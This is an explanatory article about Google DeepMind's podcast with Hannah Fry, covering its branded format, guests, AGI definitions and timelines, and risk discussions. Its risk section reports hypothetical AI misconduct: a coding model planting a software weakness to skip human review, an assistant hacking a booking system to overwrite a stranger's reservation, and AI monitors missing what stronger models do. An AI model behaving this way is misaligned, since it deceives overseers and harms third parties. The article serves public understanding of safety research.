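# Google DeepMind: The Podcast with Hannah Fry, 2024 to 2025

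## What the podcast is and who makes it

*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* is a series about artificial intelligence (AI). The AI company Google DeepMind commissions it, and the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry presents it. The first episodes came out in August 2019, and by 24 November 2026 there were 53, not counting trailers. Most are about the company's own work.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. The lab became famous for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot, so the researchers who talk to Fry about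 the future of AI work for a company that sells AI products.

Their long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas an AGI could take on new kinds of mental work much as a person can. The guests differ on how demanding that definition should be. Hassabis (2023) recalled in a message to staff that when the company began, many people thought general AI was a "farfetched science fiction technology". Much of the recent discussion on the show is about agents, which are AI systems that can take actions to complete a task, while a chatbot only answers. An agent might find a holiday, compare prices and book it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend and value, and it matters more once a system can act unsupervised.

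Fry is the University of Cambridge's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics. She used to hold a chair in the mathematics of cities at University College London, and Google DeepMind's page for the show, *The Podcast*, still lists that post. She makes programmes for the BBC and wrote *Hello World*, a book about living with algorithms. In 2026 she won the Leelavati Prize for bringing mathematics to the public, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Hannah Fry wins Leelavati Prize*.

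### From laboratory visits to long interviews

DeepMind started the podcast because people at science festivals and talks kept asking its staff what AI is, what it is for and whether it is safe. In *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, Fildes and Christie (2019) wrote that they wanted to reach curious people with no technical background. They had noticed plenty of discussion of the outcomes of AI research but "surprisingly little about how AI research is done", so they began with what researchers do all day. The first season had eight parts, on subjects such as neuroscience, games and robotics, and ended on 17 September 2019 with an extended interview with Hassabis. Fildes and Christie said they did not know whether they should make more.

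The second season came more than two years after the first and ran from 25 January to 15 March 2022. DeepMind advertised nine episodes, six months of recording and over 30 interviews. Both seasons were documentaries in which Fry toured the laboratories, met several people in each episode and linked their contributions with narration. An outside production company, Whistledown, made both seasons, and its catalogue page, *DeepMind*, lists Google as the client.

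A gap of 29 months followed. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and AI became a topic of daily conversation. On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Fry had visited the laboratory in 2019 to ask about board games and robot arms. It was now responsible for the technology its parent company was relying on to keep its position.

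The show returned on 14 August 2024 with two episodes, one an interview with Hassabis and the other with the research director Douglas Eck about creativity. Eleven more episodes came out by 20 December. The 2025 run had fourteen episodes, from 10 April to 16 December, and ended with Hassabis again, in an episode described in the notes published under Fry's name as an "annual check-in".

Its makers had also changed the format from narrated documentaries to long interviews. Fry now usually talks to one guest, sometimes two, for the whole episode. The 27 episodes from 2024 and 2025 run from 25 to 57 minutes and average about 45. A camera crew films them for YouTube, and they also go out as audio. In a long interview, a guest can develop an argument and Fry can return to a weak point. But most episodes have only one point of view besides hers, while each documentary had several people, though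 most of them also worked for DeepMind.

The size of the podcast's audience is hard to establish. DeepMind was already calling the show "chart-topping" in 2022, but more recent chart positions are lower. MyPodcastData's *Google DeepMind* lists it between 33rd and 70th among science podcasts on Apple's British chart from 7 to 16 June 2026, three months after the latest episode, and between 28th and 49th on Spotify's in late March and early April. These charts show only rank, not audience size. On YouTube, Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, the interview of August 2024, had 199,365 views at an undated count, when the channel had 663,000 subscribers.

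### Who decides what goes in

The credits of each full episode end with the line "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". In its description of the show on podcast apps, Google DeepMind promises, "No hype. No spin, just compelling discussions and grand scientific ambition." Unlike the programmes Fry makes for the BBC, the podcast goes from the company to listeners without a broadcaster in between.

The show is a branded podcast, one that a company pays for as part of its public communication. Its second season won a prize in the Lovie Awards' *Best Branded Podcast or Segment* category (2022), and the winning team included DeepMind's head of creative and marketing. The show also received two Webby nominations, one for science and education and one for technology. The Webby Awards' *DeepMind* entry lists Fry as a freelance host and both the commissioner and the content producer, Emma Yousif, as DeepMind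 staff. Yousif has been "Commissioner & Producer" since the show returned in 2024. The series producer, Dan Hardoon, worked on the early seasons from Whistledown and stayed on. Rami Tzabar edits the show, and the 2024 credits list his company as TellTale Studios.

The only direct statement about how topics were chosen is from 2019, when Fildes and Christie wrote that the company and Fry had spent twelve months choosing them together. They said most guests were DeepMind staff, "a practical decision" that made it easier to record interviews and test ideas, and invited listeners to say whether the series should look beyond the company.

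In 2024 and 2025, the podcast still drew nearly all its guests from Google DeepMind and other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company: Google Labs, the driverless-car firm Waymo, and the drug-design firm Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs. Murray Shanahan, a philosopher of AI, holds a chair at Imperial College London but is also a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. The clearest exceptions are the Nobel laureates Paul Nurse and Jennifer Doudna, who answered audience questions at a science forum. The Go professional Fan Hui also joined the end of one episode. The episode notes list no guests from regulators, rival laboratories or groups that campaign against the company's plans.

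This arrangement affects listeners most through the questions that go unasked. The company picks the subjects and supplies the guests, and when a guest describes its safety policy, Fry is the only person in the room who might object. The guests know their subject at first hand, and the arrangement doesn't make their statements false. What Hassabis or Legg says on the show is good evidence of what the company's leaders wanted a general audience to hear, but it needs support from other sources as evidence that the company does what they describe.

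The podcast has included some material that a cautious publicity department might have left out. The 2022 episode on robotics covered why so many robot demonstrations are "faking it". The reading list for a 2019 episode on ethics included an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into biased software in criminal sentencing, and work on AI bias by the researcher Joy Buolamwini. The list for the August 2024 episode on safety is narrower, with only the company's Frontier Safety Framework (its policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities) and a paper by its own researchers on how to run such tests.

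A few known facts bear on Fry's editorial freedom: she is a freelancer, she helped choose the subjects of the first season, and she spends the last minutes of some episodes on her own reflections. It is unclear from the credits and the launch post who approves the final edit, whether guests see the questions beforehand, or whether the company can remove an answer.

Fry gives her own opinions outside the podcast. In February 2026 she presented *AI Confidential*, a three-part BBC series about people whose lives AI has changed. In the BBC Science Focus interview *'I don’t think it’s that weird'*, she said her greatest fear is that AI will draw people away from one another. She also worried that an agent might shut down a country's power supply, but said the companies know of this risk and are trying to design around it. She hoped for clean fusion energy and cures for all diseases, and argued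 that the public should worry, since without worry "nothing's going to change".

### The episodes and their subjects

The episodes below are the main ones on AGI, risk, regulation and science.

| Date | Guest and post at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2024 | Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive | The AI boom, safety and the approach to AGI |
| 28 August 2024 | Anca Dragan, lead for AI safety and alignment | Alignment and existential threats |
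| 9 October 2024 | Pushmeet Kohli, vice-president of research | AI in scientific discovery |
| 11 November 2024 | Iason Gabriel, senior staff research scientist | The ethics of AI assistants |
| 21 November 2024 | Hassabis, with Nurse, Doudna and Jumper | AI for Science Forum |
| 5 December 2024 | Nicklas Lundblad, director of public policy | Regulation |
| 10 April 2025 | David Silver, vice-president of reinforcement learning | AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data |
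| 24 April 2025 | Murray Shanahan, principal scientist | Consciousness and reasoning |
| 5 June 2025 | Max Jaderberg and Rebecca Paul, Isomorphic Labs | Drug design |
| 9 and 16 October 2025 | John "Four" Flynn, vice-president of security and privacy | Cybersecurity, in two parts |
| 28 November 2025 | John Jumper, AlphaFold researcher | AlphaFold, five years on |
| 11 December 2025 | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | The arrival of AGI |
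| 16 December 2025 | Demis Hassabis | The future of intelligence |

This selection makes the series look more concerned with risk than it was. Risk is less prominent when all 27 episodes are sorted by main subject, based on their titles and the notes that podcast directories carry under Fry's name.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, products and applications | 7 | 4 | 11 |
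| Science and health | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| AGI and the nature of intelligence | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety, ethics or regulation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Seventeen episodes are mainly about products or science. Three, all from 2024, are mainly about safety, ethics or regulation, and together they last about two and a quarter hours out of about 20 in total. The closest equivalents in 2025 were Flynn's two episodes on cybersecurity, which covered attackers and how to stop them, and touched on the security problems that agents may bring.

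Some of the sorting is debatable. Eck's episode on creativity is counted under products but also covered attribution for AI-made work, and Shanahan's could be counted under ethics. The totals also leave out what guests said about risk in episodes on other subjects. In the August 2024 interview, Hassabis and Fry spent nearly ten of the fifty minutes on open-source AI and regulation, and the two interviews of December 2025 discuss the dangers of AGI at some length. Still, the series as a whole covered what the company's systems can do far more than how anyone might control them.

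Google DeepMind released nine more episodes between 10 March and 24 November 2026. They covered ten years of AlphaGo, large populations of interacting agents, the inner workings of AI models, uncertainty, weather forecasting, watermarks for AI output, the genome model AlphaGenome 2, Gemini and the path to AGI, and the brain. The Gemini episode, with the company's senior vice-president Koray Kavukcuoglu, also discussed recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems building better AI systems.

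## AGI: what the guests meant by it and when they expected it

Shane Legg gave the show's fullest definition of AGI on 11 December 2025, and Demis Hassabis gave his own dates for it five days later. Both interviews have full machine-made transcripts, which garble some names but leave the arguments clear. Hassabis also discussed AGI in August 2024, and the source for those remarks is a listener's detailed notes.

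### Legg's scale

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg described three levels of AI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He set the bar there because a lower one would include systems that fail at things we expect anyone to be able to do, and a higher one would exclude many people, whom we already consider generally intelligent. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including exceptional feats such as inventing a theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is equally general but far more capable than any human. Legg has tried several times to define ASI precisely, but each definition had a serious problem.

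On this scale, minimal AGI need not change the world when it arrives. Its makers might have matched most people's abilities and still have no idea how to build an AI that could do what Einstein did. Legg thinks of minimal AGI as a historical marker, the point at which machine intelligence belongs in roughly the same category as human intelligence.

He partly blames himself for the confusion about the term. He suggested "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a name for the old ambition of building thinking machines, and he meant it as the name of a field. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, which turned it into a kind of object that needed a definition, and nobody had fixed one. (Legg learned years later that a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security had already used the term, in a sense close to his.)

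### How he would test for it

Legg would first test an AI on a set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which he knew how well people typically do. An AI that fell short on any of them would not qualify as AGI. If it passed them all, he would give a team a month or two, or longer, to find an ordinary cognitive task at which it fails. The team could look inside the system and use any method it liked. If the team found nothing after months of searching, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes. He had outlined the same procedure two years earlier to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

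Developers can build a system to pass a fixed test, and the search guards against this. But it can show only that failures are hard to find. The result also depends on what "typically" means, and Legg did not say whether a task counts if half of adults can do it or only if nearly all can.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Legg and colleagues that Google DeepMind's episode notes recommend, grades systems by performance as well as generality. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Minimal AGI is closest to Competent, but the paper's standard is stricter in that it compares the system with people who have the relevant skill rather than with people in general. It is also more lenient, because it requires success only on most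 tasks, whereas Legg said on the podcast that one failure was enough to disqualify a system. An AI that failed at a single kind of task could therefore be a Competent AGI without being a minimal one.

Fry suggested some other definitions of AGI to Legg. One was a checklist of tasks or an exam, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across many academic subjects. Another was a robot chef that could work in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a third was an AI that could turn $100,000 into a million. Legg replied that a trading program might make the money but do nothing else, while plenty of people would fail to make it. A system might also pass any fixed list of tasks and still be unable to do something that almost anyone can. His own definition covers only cognitive work, so an AI could meet it without physical skills such as cooking.

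Google DeepMind has since moved some way towards Legg's battery of tests. According to AInauten's *Why Google DeepMind Just Abandoned Single-Score AI Testing*, a new company framework profiles systems on ten cognitive dimensions, including perception, reasoning and social cognition, instead of giving them a single score. AInauten objects that whoever chooses the measures also decides what counts as intelligent. This objection applies to Legg's battery too, though a hostile team of outsiders would reduce the problem.

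### The dates

Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI "three, four, five, six years later". In August 2024, Hassabis said that AGI in the next decade would not surprise him, and that DeepMind, which its founders planned in 2010 as a twenty-year project, was on schedule. In StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), he said that some people had very short timelines and that "even ours are five to 10 years".

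| Date of statement | Speaker | Forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Hassabis | AGI in the next decade would be no surprise | By 2034 |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | Even odds by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Legg | Full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI | 2031 to 2034, counted from 2028 |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
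| May 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |

Legg's range for full AGI falls entirely inside the range Hassabis gave that same week. Legg seems to expect AGI years before Hassabis does, but much of that gap may come from the two men defining AGI differently. Legg told Fry that he often asks people about their timelines and finds that he agrees with what they expect and differs only on the definition.

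How far this explains the gap depends on how Hassabis defines AGI, and he gave Fry no formal definition. He did say that a general intelligence should be "consistent across the board", which sounds like minimal AGI. Elsewhere he has set a higher standard. *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of his April 2026 conversation with the investor Garry Tan, mentions an "Einstein test" for genuine creativity, which corresponds to full AGI.

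Legg's 2028 date is a median, meaning he thinks AGI is as likely to come after that year as before it. When Patel asked him about it in 2023, he imagined people telling him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and answered, "Come on, I said 50% chance." His dates for full AGI depend on when minimal AGI arrives, so they are uncertain too. If minimal AGI took until 2032 and full AGI followed three to six years later, full AGI would arrive between 2035 and 2038, mostly beyond Hassabis's range and beyond the decade that Legg allowed.

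Hassabis narrowed his forecast in 2026. In a May talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said AGI was "only a few years away" and gave the year as 2030, plus or minus one. (The automatic transcript has "20, 30", but he clearly means the year.) He told Axios it could come in four years or sooner, which Axios attributed to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical approach (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). The late end of his range came forward by about four years, while the early end barely moved. If he does mean something like full AGI, he now expects it slightly sooner than Legg did in December 2025.

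The company's public language also changed. In September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika introduced it with the words "As we near AGI".

### Has Legg been right before?

Fry told listeners that Legg has "had a habit of being right in the past". Legg said that anyone could find his forecast on his blog from 2009. Patel read him a post from 2011, in which Legg wrote that he would "once again leave my prediction" unchanged. The words "once again" suggest that he made the forecast before 2011, but they don't establish what he wrote in 2009.

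The 2011 forecast was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. In a log-normal distribution, the median is the cube root of the mean squared times the mode, all measured from a starting date. Counted from 2011, the mean is 17 years away and the mode 14, which puts the median, or even-odds date, 15.9 years away, at about the end of 2026. (Starting the count in 2001 gives almost the same answer.) Legg's even-odds date has therefore moved later by a year or so since 2011, which is very little for a forecast of this kind. The middle 80% of the 2011 curve runs from about 2021 to 2036, which shows how uncertain he was.

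Legg told Patel that he formed the view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, so algorithms that could use them would become valuable. He calculated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. That part came true, and he deserves credit for predicting it so early. In 2023 he also correctly predicted that the next landmark would be models that handle images and video as well as text.

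The date he forecast for AGI itself has not yet arrived, so nobody can count that forecast among his successes. Even in 2029 it will be hard to score, because one outcome can't show whether a forecaster was right to give something a 50% chance. A fair judgement would need many such forecasts.

### Overhyped now, underrated later

The August 2024 episode was called "Unreasonably Effective AI", and Hassabis has since explained why the effectiveness of language models surprised him. They learn mostly by predicting text, and he had expected a system to need some experience of acting in the world before it could understand much about it. In December 2025 he told Fry that language held more information about the world than he, and perhaps even linguists, had imagined. At Stanford he said the effectiveness of transformers, the design behind these models, was probably his only scientific surprise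 in 15 years. He suggested that models also gain some knowledge of reality from the people who rate their answers during training, because those people live in the world.

He told Fry that the company splits its effort about evenly between scaling and new ideas, and that he would bet AGI needs both. He said he had seen no "wall" in progress, though each new model brought smaller gains than in the early years.

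Hassabis told Fry in both interviews that people overrate AI in the short term and underrate it in the long term. In 2024 he was referring to start-ups with unready ideas and inflated claims about what current systems could do. In 2025 his example was investors valuing companies at tens of billions of dollars before the companies had properly started. Both claims can be true, because a start-up's price has little to do with what AGI might eventually do. But he never said when the short term ends, so the claim is difficult to test.

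His later remarks count against the first half of it, because by his own account he had underestimated at least some short-term progress. In August 2024 he said that AI did not yet work as a digital assistant. In the same December interview he said the past year had felt like ten. At Stanford five months later he said that agents had become genuinely useful in people's work, and that "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out" had already arrived.

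### What was still missing

Hassabis and Legg both told Fry that the systems of late 2025 were badly uneven. Hassabis called this "jagged" intelligence and said the models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes on simple logic problems, and could not play a decent game of chess. Legg pointed out that they spoke some 150 languages, more than any human, but had trouble with visual reasoning. For example, a model might misjudge which of two cars was larger when one was farther away, or miscount the lines meeting at one point of a diagram.

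They also agreed that models lack continual learning. A new employee learns the job over months, whereas a model stops learning when its training ends. Legg, who explained this most fully to Patel, compared the model with a brain. In his comparison, the text a model is currently working on resembles working memory, and its trained parameters resemble the slow learning of the cortex. The model lacks something like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He suggested storing new information separately and later training it into the model. Legg had identified this gap in 2023, when he saw no fundamental obstacle to closing it, and two years later he still listed it as missing.

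Hassabis added that models are poor at estimating their own uncertainty. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a protein structure, and Fry asked why Gemini could not do the same. Hassabis replied that a language model calculates a probability for each next word or piece of a word, but those probabilities don't measure how likely a whole statement is to be true. He thought models would have to review their answers before giving them, as a careful speaker does.

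Most of these gaps were still open in 2026. In January Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and in April he still listed it as a gap, along with memory and long-term reasoning. Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Gemini, agreed in an interview after Google's May conference, which the Chinese site Phoenix Tech published as *对话Gemini负责人* (2026). He favoured giving a model a personal store of files to consult, rather than training separate parameters for each user. That would help it remember a user's preferences, but it's less clear that it would let a model learn a job over time, as Legg described. Vinyals also thought images and video had not yet had a breakthrough like the one in language. The notes to the podcast's August 2026 episode on uncertainty describe AI as still lacking "self-doubt".

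Vinyals said that many people would have announced that AGI had arrived if they had seen today's models seven years ago. This helps to explain why AGI seems to stay a few years off. Legg's fixed definition is useful here because the standard it sets doesn't rise with each new model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2024 Hassabis said that nobody knew how to design a system that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis or invent a game as good as Go. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859 and which was proved with AI in November 2026, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out.

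That result was extraordinary, but Hassabis was talking about coming up with a conjecture rather than proving one. Someone proving a conjecture has a precise target and can check each step. Riemann had to notice a pattern and sense that it mattered, with no target and no way to check that his question would still be worth asking 167 years later. Hassabis made the same distinction with Go, which AlphaGo had mastered but could not have invented. According to the listener's notes, he already thought AI was close to helping substantially with proofs.

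However, proving a result also involves posing conjectures on a smaller scale, because a long proof usually requires its author to invent intermediate claims and new concepts. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can do some of what Legg reserves for full AGI. It is much weaker evidence of minimal AGI, since a system that can settle a famous problem might still fail to learn a new job. Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google's AI developer tools, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that he expected "jagged" superintelligence in fields such as mathematics well before AGI.

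### Why the brain is not the limit

Fry asked Legg whether AI would go beyond human intelligence, and he answered by comparing a brain with a data centre.

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About a million |
| Signal frequency | About 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 100 million |
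| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

He said human intelligence could "absolutely not" be the upper limit, given machines' advantages of six to eight orders of magnitude on all four measures. Machines already run faster, lift more and see further than people, and he expected them to surpass people at thinking too.

The figures support the modest conclusion that there's no physical reason to think human intelligence is the most that matter can achieve. Evolution had to build a brain that fits in a skull and runs on food, and engineers work under neither limit. But power, weight and speed are only inputs to a mind. The table could equally be evidence of how much algorithms matter, because in 2025 a data centre with ten million times the brain's power still could not learn a job as a person does, though it was also serving many users at once.

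Extra computing power also helps with some problems far more than others. If the work doubles with each step a system looks ahead, ten million times the computation lets it look only about 23 steps further. Legg allowed for this when he told Fry that a superintelligence might be barely better than people at certain things. The comparison doesn't help with dates either, because data centres already had these advantages when he spoke, and he made the outcome depend on progress in understanding "how to build intelligent systems".

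Hassabis drew on the theory of computation to ask whether an ordinary computer could in principle reproduce everything a brain does. He guessed that it could, since nobody has found anything in nature that is impossible to compute. The physicist Roger Penrose suspects that consciousness depends on quantum effects, and Hassabis accepted that ordinary computers might fall short if Penrose is right. He is working on the assumption that they are enough "until physics shows me otherwise".

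### Kavukcuoglu's different measure

Koray Kavukcuoglu came on the show on 19 November 2026. By then he had taken over Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. The most detailed account of what he said is *Deepmind: KI-Agenten forschen an Gemini mit* (Schock, 2026), but Schock relied on another news site's summary and did not watch the interview.

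By that account, Kavukcuoglu said there will never be a benchmark for AGI, because no test captures the core of intelligence. He would look instead at whether people trust everyday products enough to leave decisions to them, as they do with colleagues. Legg would agree that no single test is enough, but his own proposal measures what a machine can do rather than how people respond to it. The two approaches could easily give different results, since people may trust a charming system that makes serious mistakes, or refuse to rely on one that makes hardly any. Companies also need trust to sell products, so Kavukcuoglu's definition brings the scientific goal conveniently close to the commercial one.

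Others at Google question whether AGI will be a single system. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggests that it may emerge from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Legg's test would need some adjustment to assess such a group, because its battery and its team of critics both examine one artificial agent.

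Kavukcuoglu also admitted that models can produce flowing water or a collision that looks right without having the physics exactly right, a gap Hassabis had described a year before. Recursive self-improvement could bring all these dates forward. Agents now control a share of the company's computing power and plan and evaluate some of the experiments for the next Gemini, but Kavukcuoglu said that fully self-improving AI was still some way off. Ten days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The two statements are consistent if he was using the term as The News International defined it, to mean AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, rather than AI that does so without them.

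## Risk: what could go wrong and what the company said it would do

In August 2024 Hassabis told Fry that there were two dangers to worry about. One is misuse, where people or governments could use AI to do harm. The other is misalignment, where an AI close to AGI could itself go "off the rails". He said they need different solutions. For example, closing a terrorist's account would not fix an AI whose own aims are wrong. These remarks come from notes that Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI safety scorecard AI Lab Watch, posted two days after the episode under the title *Demis Hassabis*.

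Hassabis placed himself between the famous people who see no risk and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who sees a lot. That is a wide range, and the notes contain no estimate of how likely he thought a disaster was.

Some harms fit neither of his categories. Dragan (2024) used four categories in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published that October. Besides misuse and misalignment, she listed accidents, in which an AI with power over an important decision makes a mistake, and systemic risks, which she said she finds "really hard".

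In December 2025, Fry also asked Hassabis about people who talk to chatbots so much that they radicalise themselves. Nobody intends that harm, and the chatbot may be giving users what they like. Hassabis agreed that overly flattering systems had created echo chambers. He said his team had given Gemini 3 a "scientific personality" that pushes back in a friendly way, for instance when someone insists that the earth is flat. Users could make it funnier or more talkative, but everyone would get the same core personality. He admitted that people also want support for their ideas, so the balance is hard to get right.

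### Why deception comes first

Hassabis wanted to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, above all deception, because a deceptive AI can invalidate the results of every other test. A model that refuses to help design a weapon may be safe, or it may have refused only because it detected the test. He also wanted tests for agency and self-replication, and said the field lacked good tests of this kind.

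In her talk, Dragan explains how ordinary training could produce a deceptive model. Suppose a company rewards a coding model whenever engineers put its changes into use. The model learns to write changes that pass review, including some with faults too subtle for the reviewers to notice. The engineers come to trust it and give it wider permissions so it can run experiments. The best way for it to get more changes accepted is now to plant a weakness in the company's software that lets it skip review.

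A model would hide such a plan only if it knew that people would object. In 2015 Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room might knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone valued it. Gemini does know that people care about such things, but she now worries that developers can't reliably make a model pursue what it knows people want, so it may do things it knows they would disapprove of. An ignorant model would be easier to correct because it wouldn't hide its mistakes.

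The story also requires a model that can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike its training. Dragan called this a big crux of the argument, and thought that without that ability "we're okay".

She connected the problem to scalable oversight, the effort to help people judge work they can't fully check alone. Her example was an assistant that can't find a free table at a restaurant, so it hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with its user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which rewards the hacking.

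### Containing something smarter than its makers

Hassabis told Fry that nobody yet knew how to contain an AGI smarter than its makers. He said normal security and sandboxes (closed computing environments) would be good enough for intermediate systems but not for such an AGI. He expected to have better ideas when the time came, perhaps including AI systems that monitor the next generation.

He returned to this in December 2025, when Fry asked about simulations full of interacting agents. He suggested running them in sandboxes, eventually with no network connection, and using other AIs to flag anything worrying, since no human could follow it all. But those monitors may not be trustworthy, because a weaker AI may miss what a stronger one is doing, and an equally strong one may have the same faults as the AI it monitors.

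In 2024 Hassabis also looked forward to "provably safe" designs for AGI. The next year Legg told Fry that "100% reliability is not a thing" and compared AI with surgery, which no honest surgeon would call completely safe. Both could be right if a proof covered only part of a system's behaviour, but listeners who had heard only Hassabis might reasonably have expected a stronger guarantee than Legg offered.

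### System two safety

Legg's main proposal is to make an AI reason about ethics before it acts. The proposal takes its name from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive "system one" thinking and slow, deliberate "system two" thinking. Legg said on the podcast that the AI would work out what the situation is, list its possible actions, predict their likely consequences and judge those against a set of values before choosing. It would write out this reasoning as a chain of thought that people could read.

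Legg gave the example of dangerous people looking for someone whose life a lie could save. An AI following the rule "never lie" would give that person away. An AI that reasoned about the case would compare the consequences of lying and of telling the truth, and might conclude that protecting a life matters more than honesty. Legg thought such an AI could in principle become more ethical than people, because it would apply its values more consistently. He also hoped that its ethics would improve as it became more intelligent.

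The example is uncomfortable for the company because its chief executive put deception first on his list of things to test for. A good AI would sometimes deceive people, and its written reasoning would be the main evidence that it had done so for a good reason.

Legg had given the argument in more detail in an earlier talk, *System Two Safety*. He said a safe AGI would need a good understanding of the world, sound reasoning and a clear specification of the values it should follow. The first two are capabilities, so he argued that nobody can separate safety from capability. He thought the specification would not be too hard for "fairly normal" human values, because a capable model would already understand them and developers would only have to point to them. He and Dragan differ most on this point. She accepted that models understand what people want, but said developers had no dependable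 way to make that the models' goal.

Fry asked how an AI would learn where a principle stops applying. Saving as many lives as possible is a reasonable rule for driverless cars, she said, but a doctor can't kill one healthy patient to save five others. Legg replied that the range of possible actions was too large for any guarantee, so developers would have to test, monitor and weigh benefits against risks. He also acknowledged that there is no single human ethics, and that an AI would have to know how norms differ from place to place.

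He volunteered that the proposal's weakest point is the need to check that the written reasoning reflects what the AI is really trying to do. Dragan had given her audience one reason to doubt that it does. A model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness was too costly to provide. It said no when it had to explain its answer, on the grounds that the happiness would be fake, but yes when it could answer only yes or no. The result shows that a model's stated principles may not govern what it does when it isn't explaining itself, though it doesn't prove that the explanation was false.

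Dragan was fairly comfortable with planning that a model writes out, since people can monitor it. She worried more about planning that happens inside the network without being written out. Better reasoning may make an AI more ethical, as Legg hopes, but it could also help the AI write justifications that satisfy a reader. Legg's answer was interpretability research, which looks inside the network for the causes of a model's behaviour.

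### The company's rules for dangerous models

Fry asked Legg whether the company holds systems back until it is confident they are safe. He said it runs a growing set of internal tests, including attempts to trick a model into helping with a bioweapon or hacking. The precautions depend on the results, he said, and "it could mean that we don't release the model". After release, the company watches for failures and may withdraw a system that fails too often.

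The policy behind this answer is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Dragan, King and Dafoe announced on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. It centres on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. The company tests for warning signs below those levels so that it has time to respond.

The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework had seven levels in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. According to the critical summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, one autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself. That matches the self-replication Hassabis mentioned to Fry three months later. Deception, his first choice, was not among the four areas, and Google DeepMind's *FSF technical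 report* treated even autonomy as a form of potential misuse. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the company added measures against deceptive models in February 2025.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, is the latest on the company's list. It sets these main levels and gives security recommendations on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where higher numbers mean stronger protection against theft of the model.

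| Area | What a model at this level could do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
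| AI research, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

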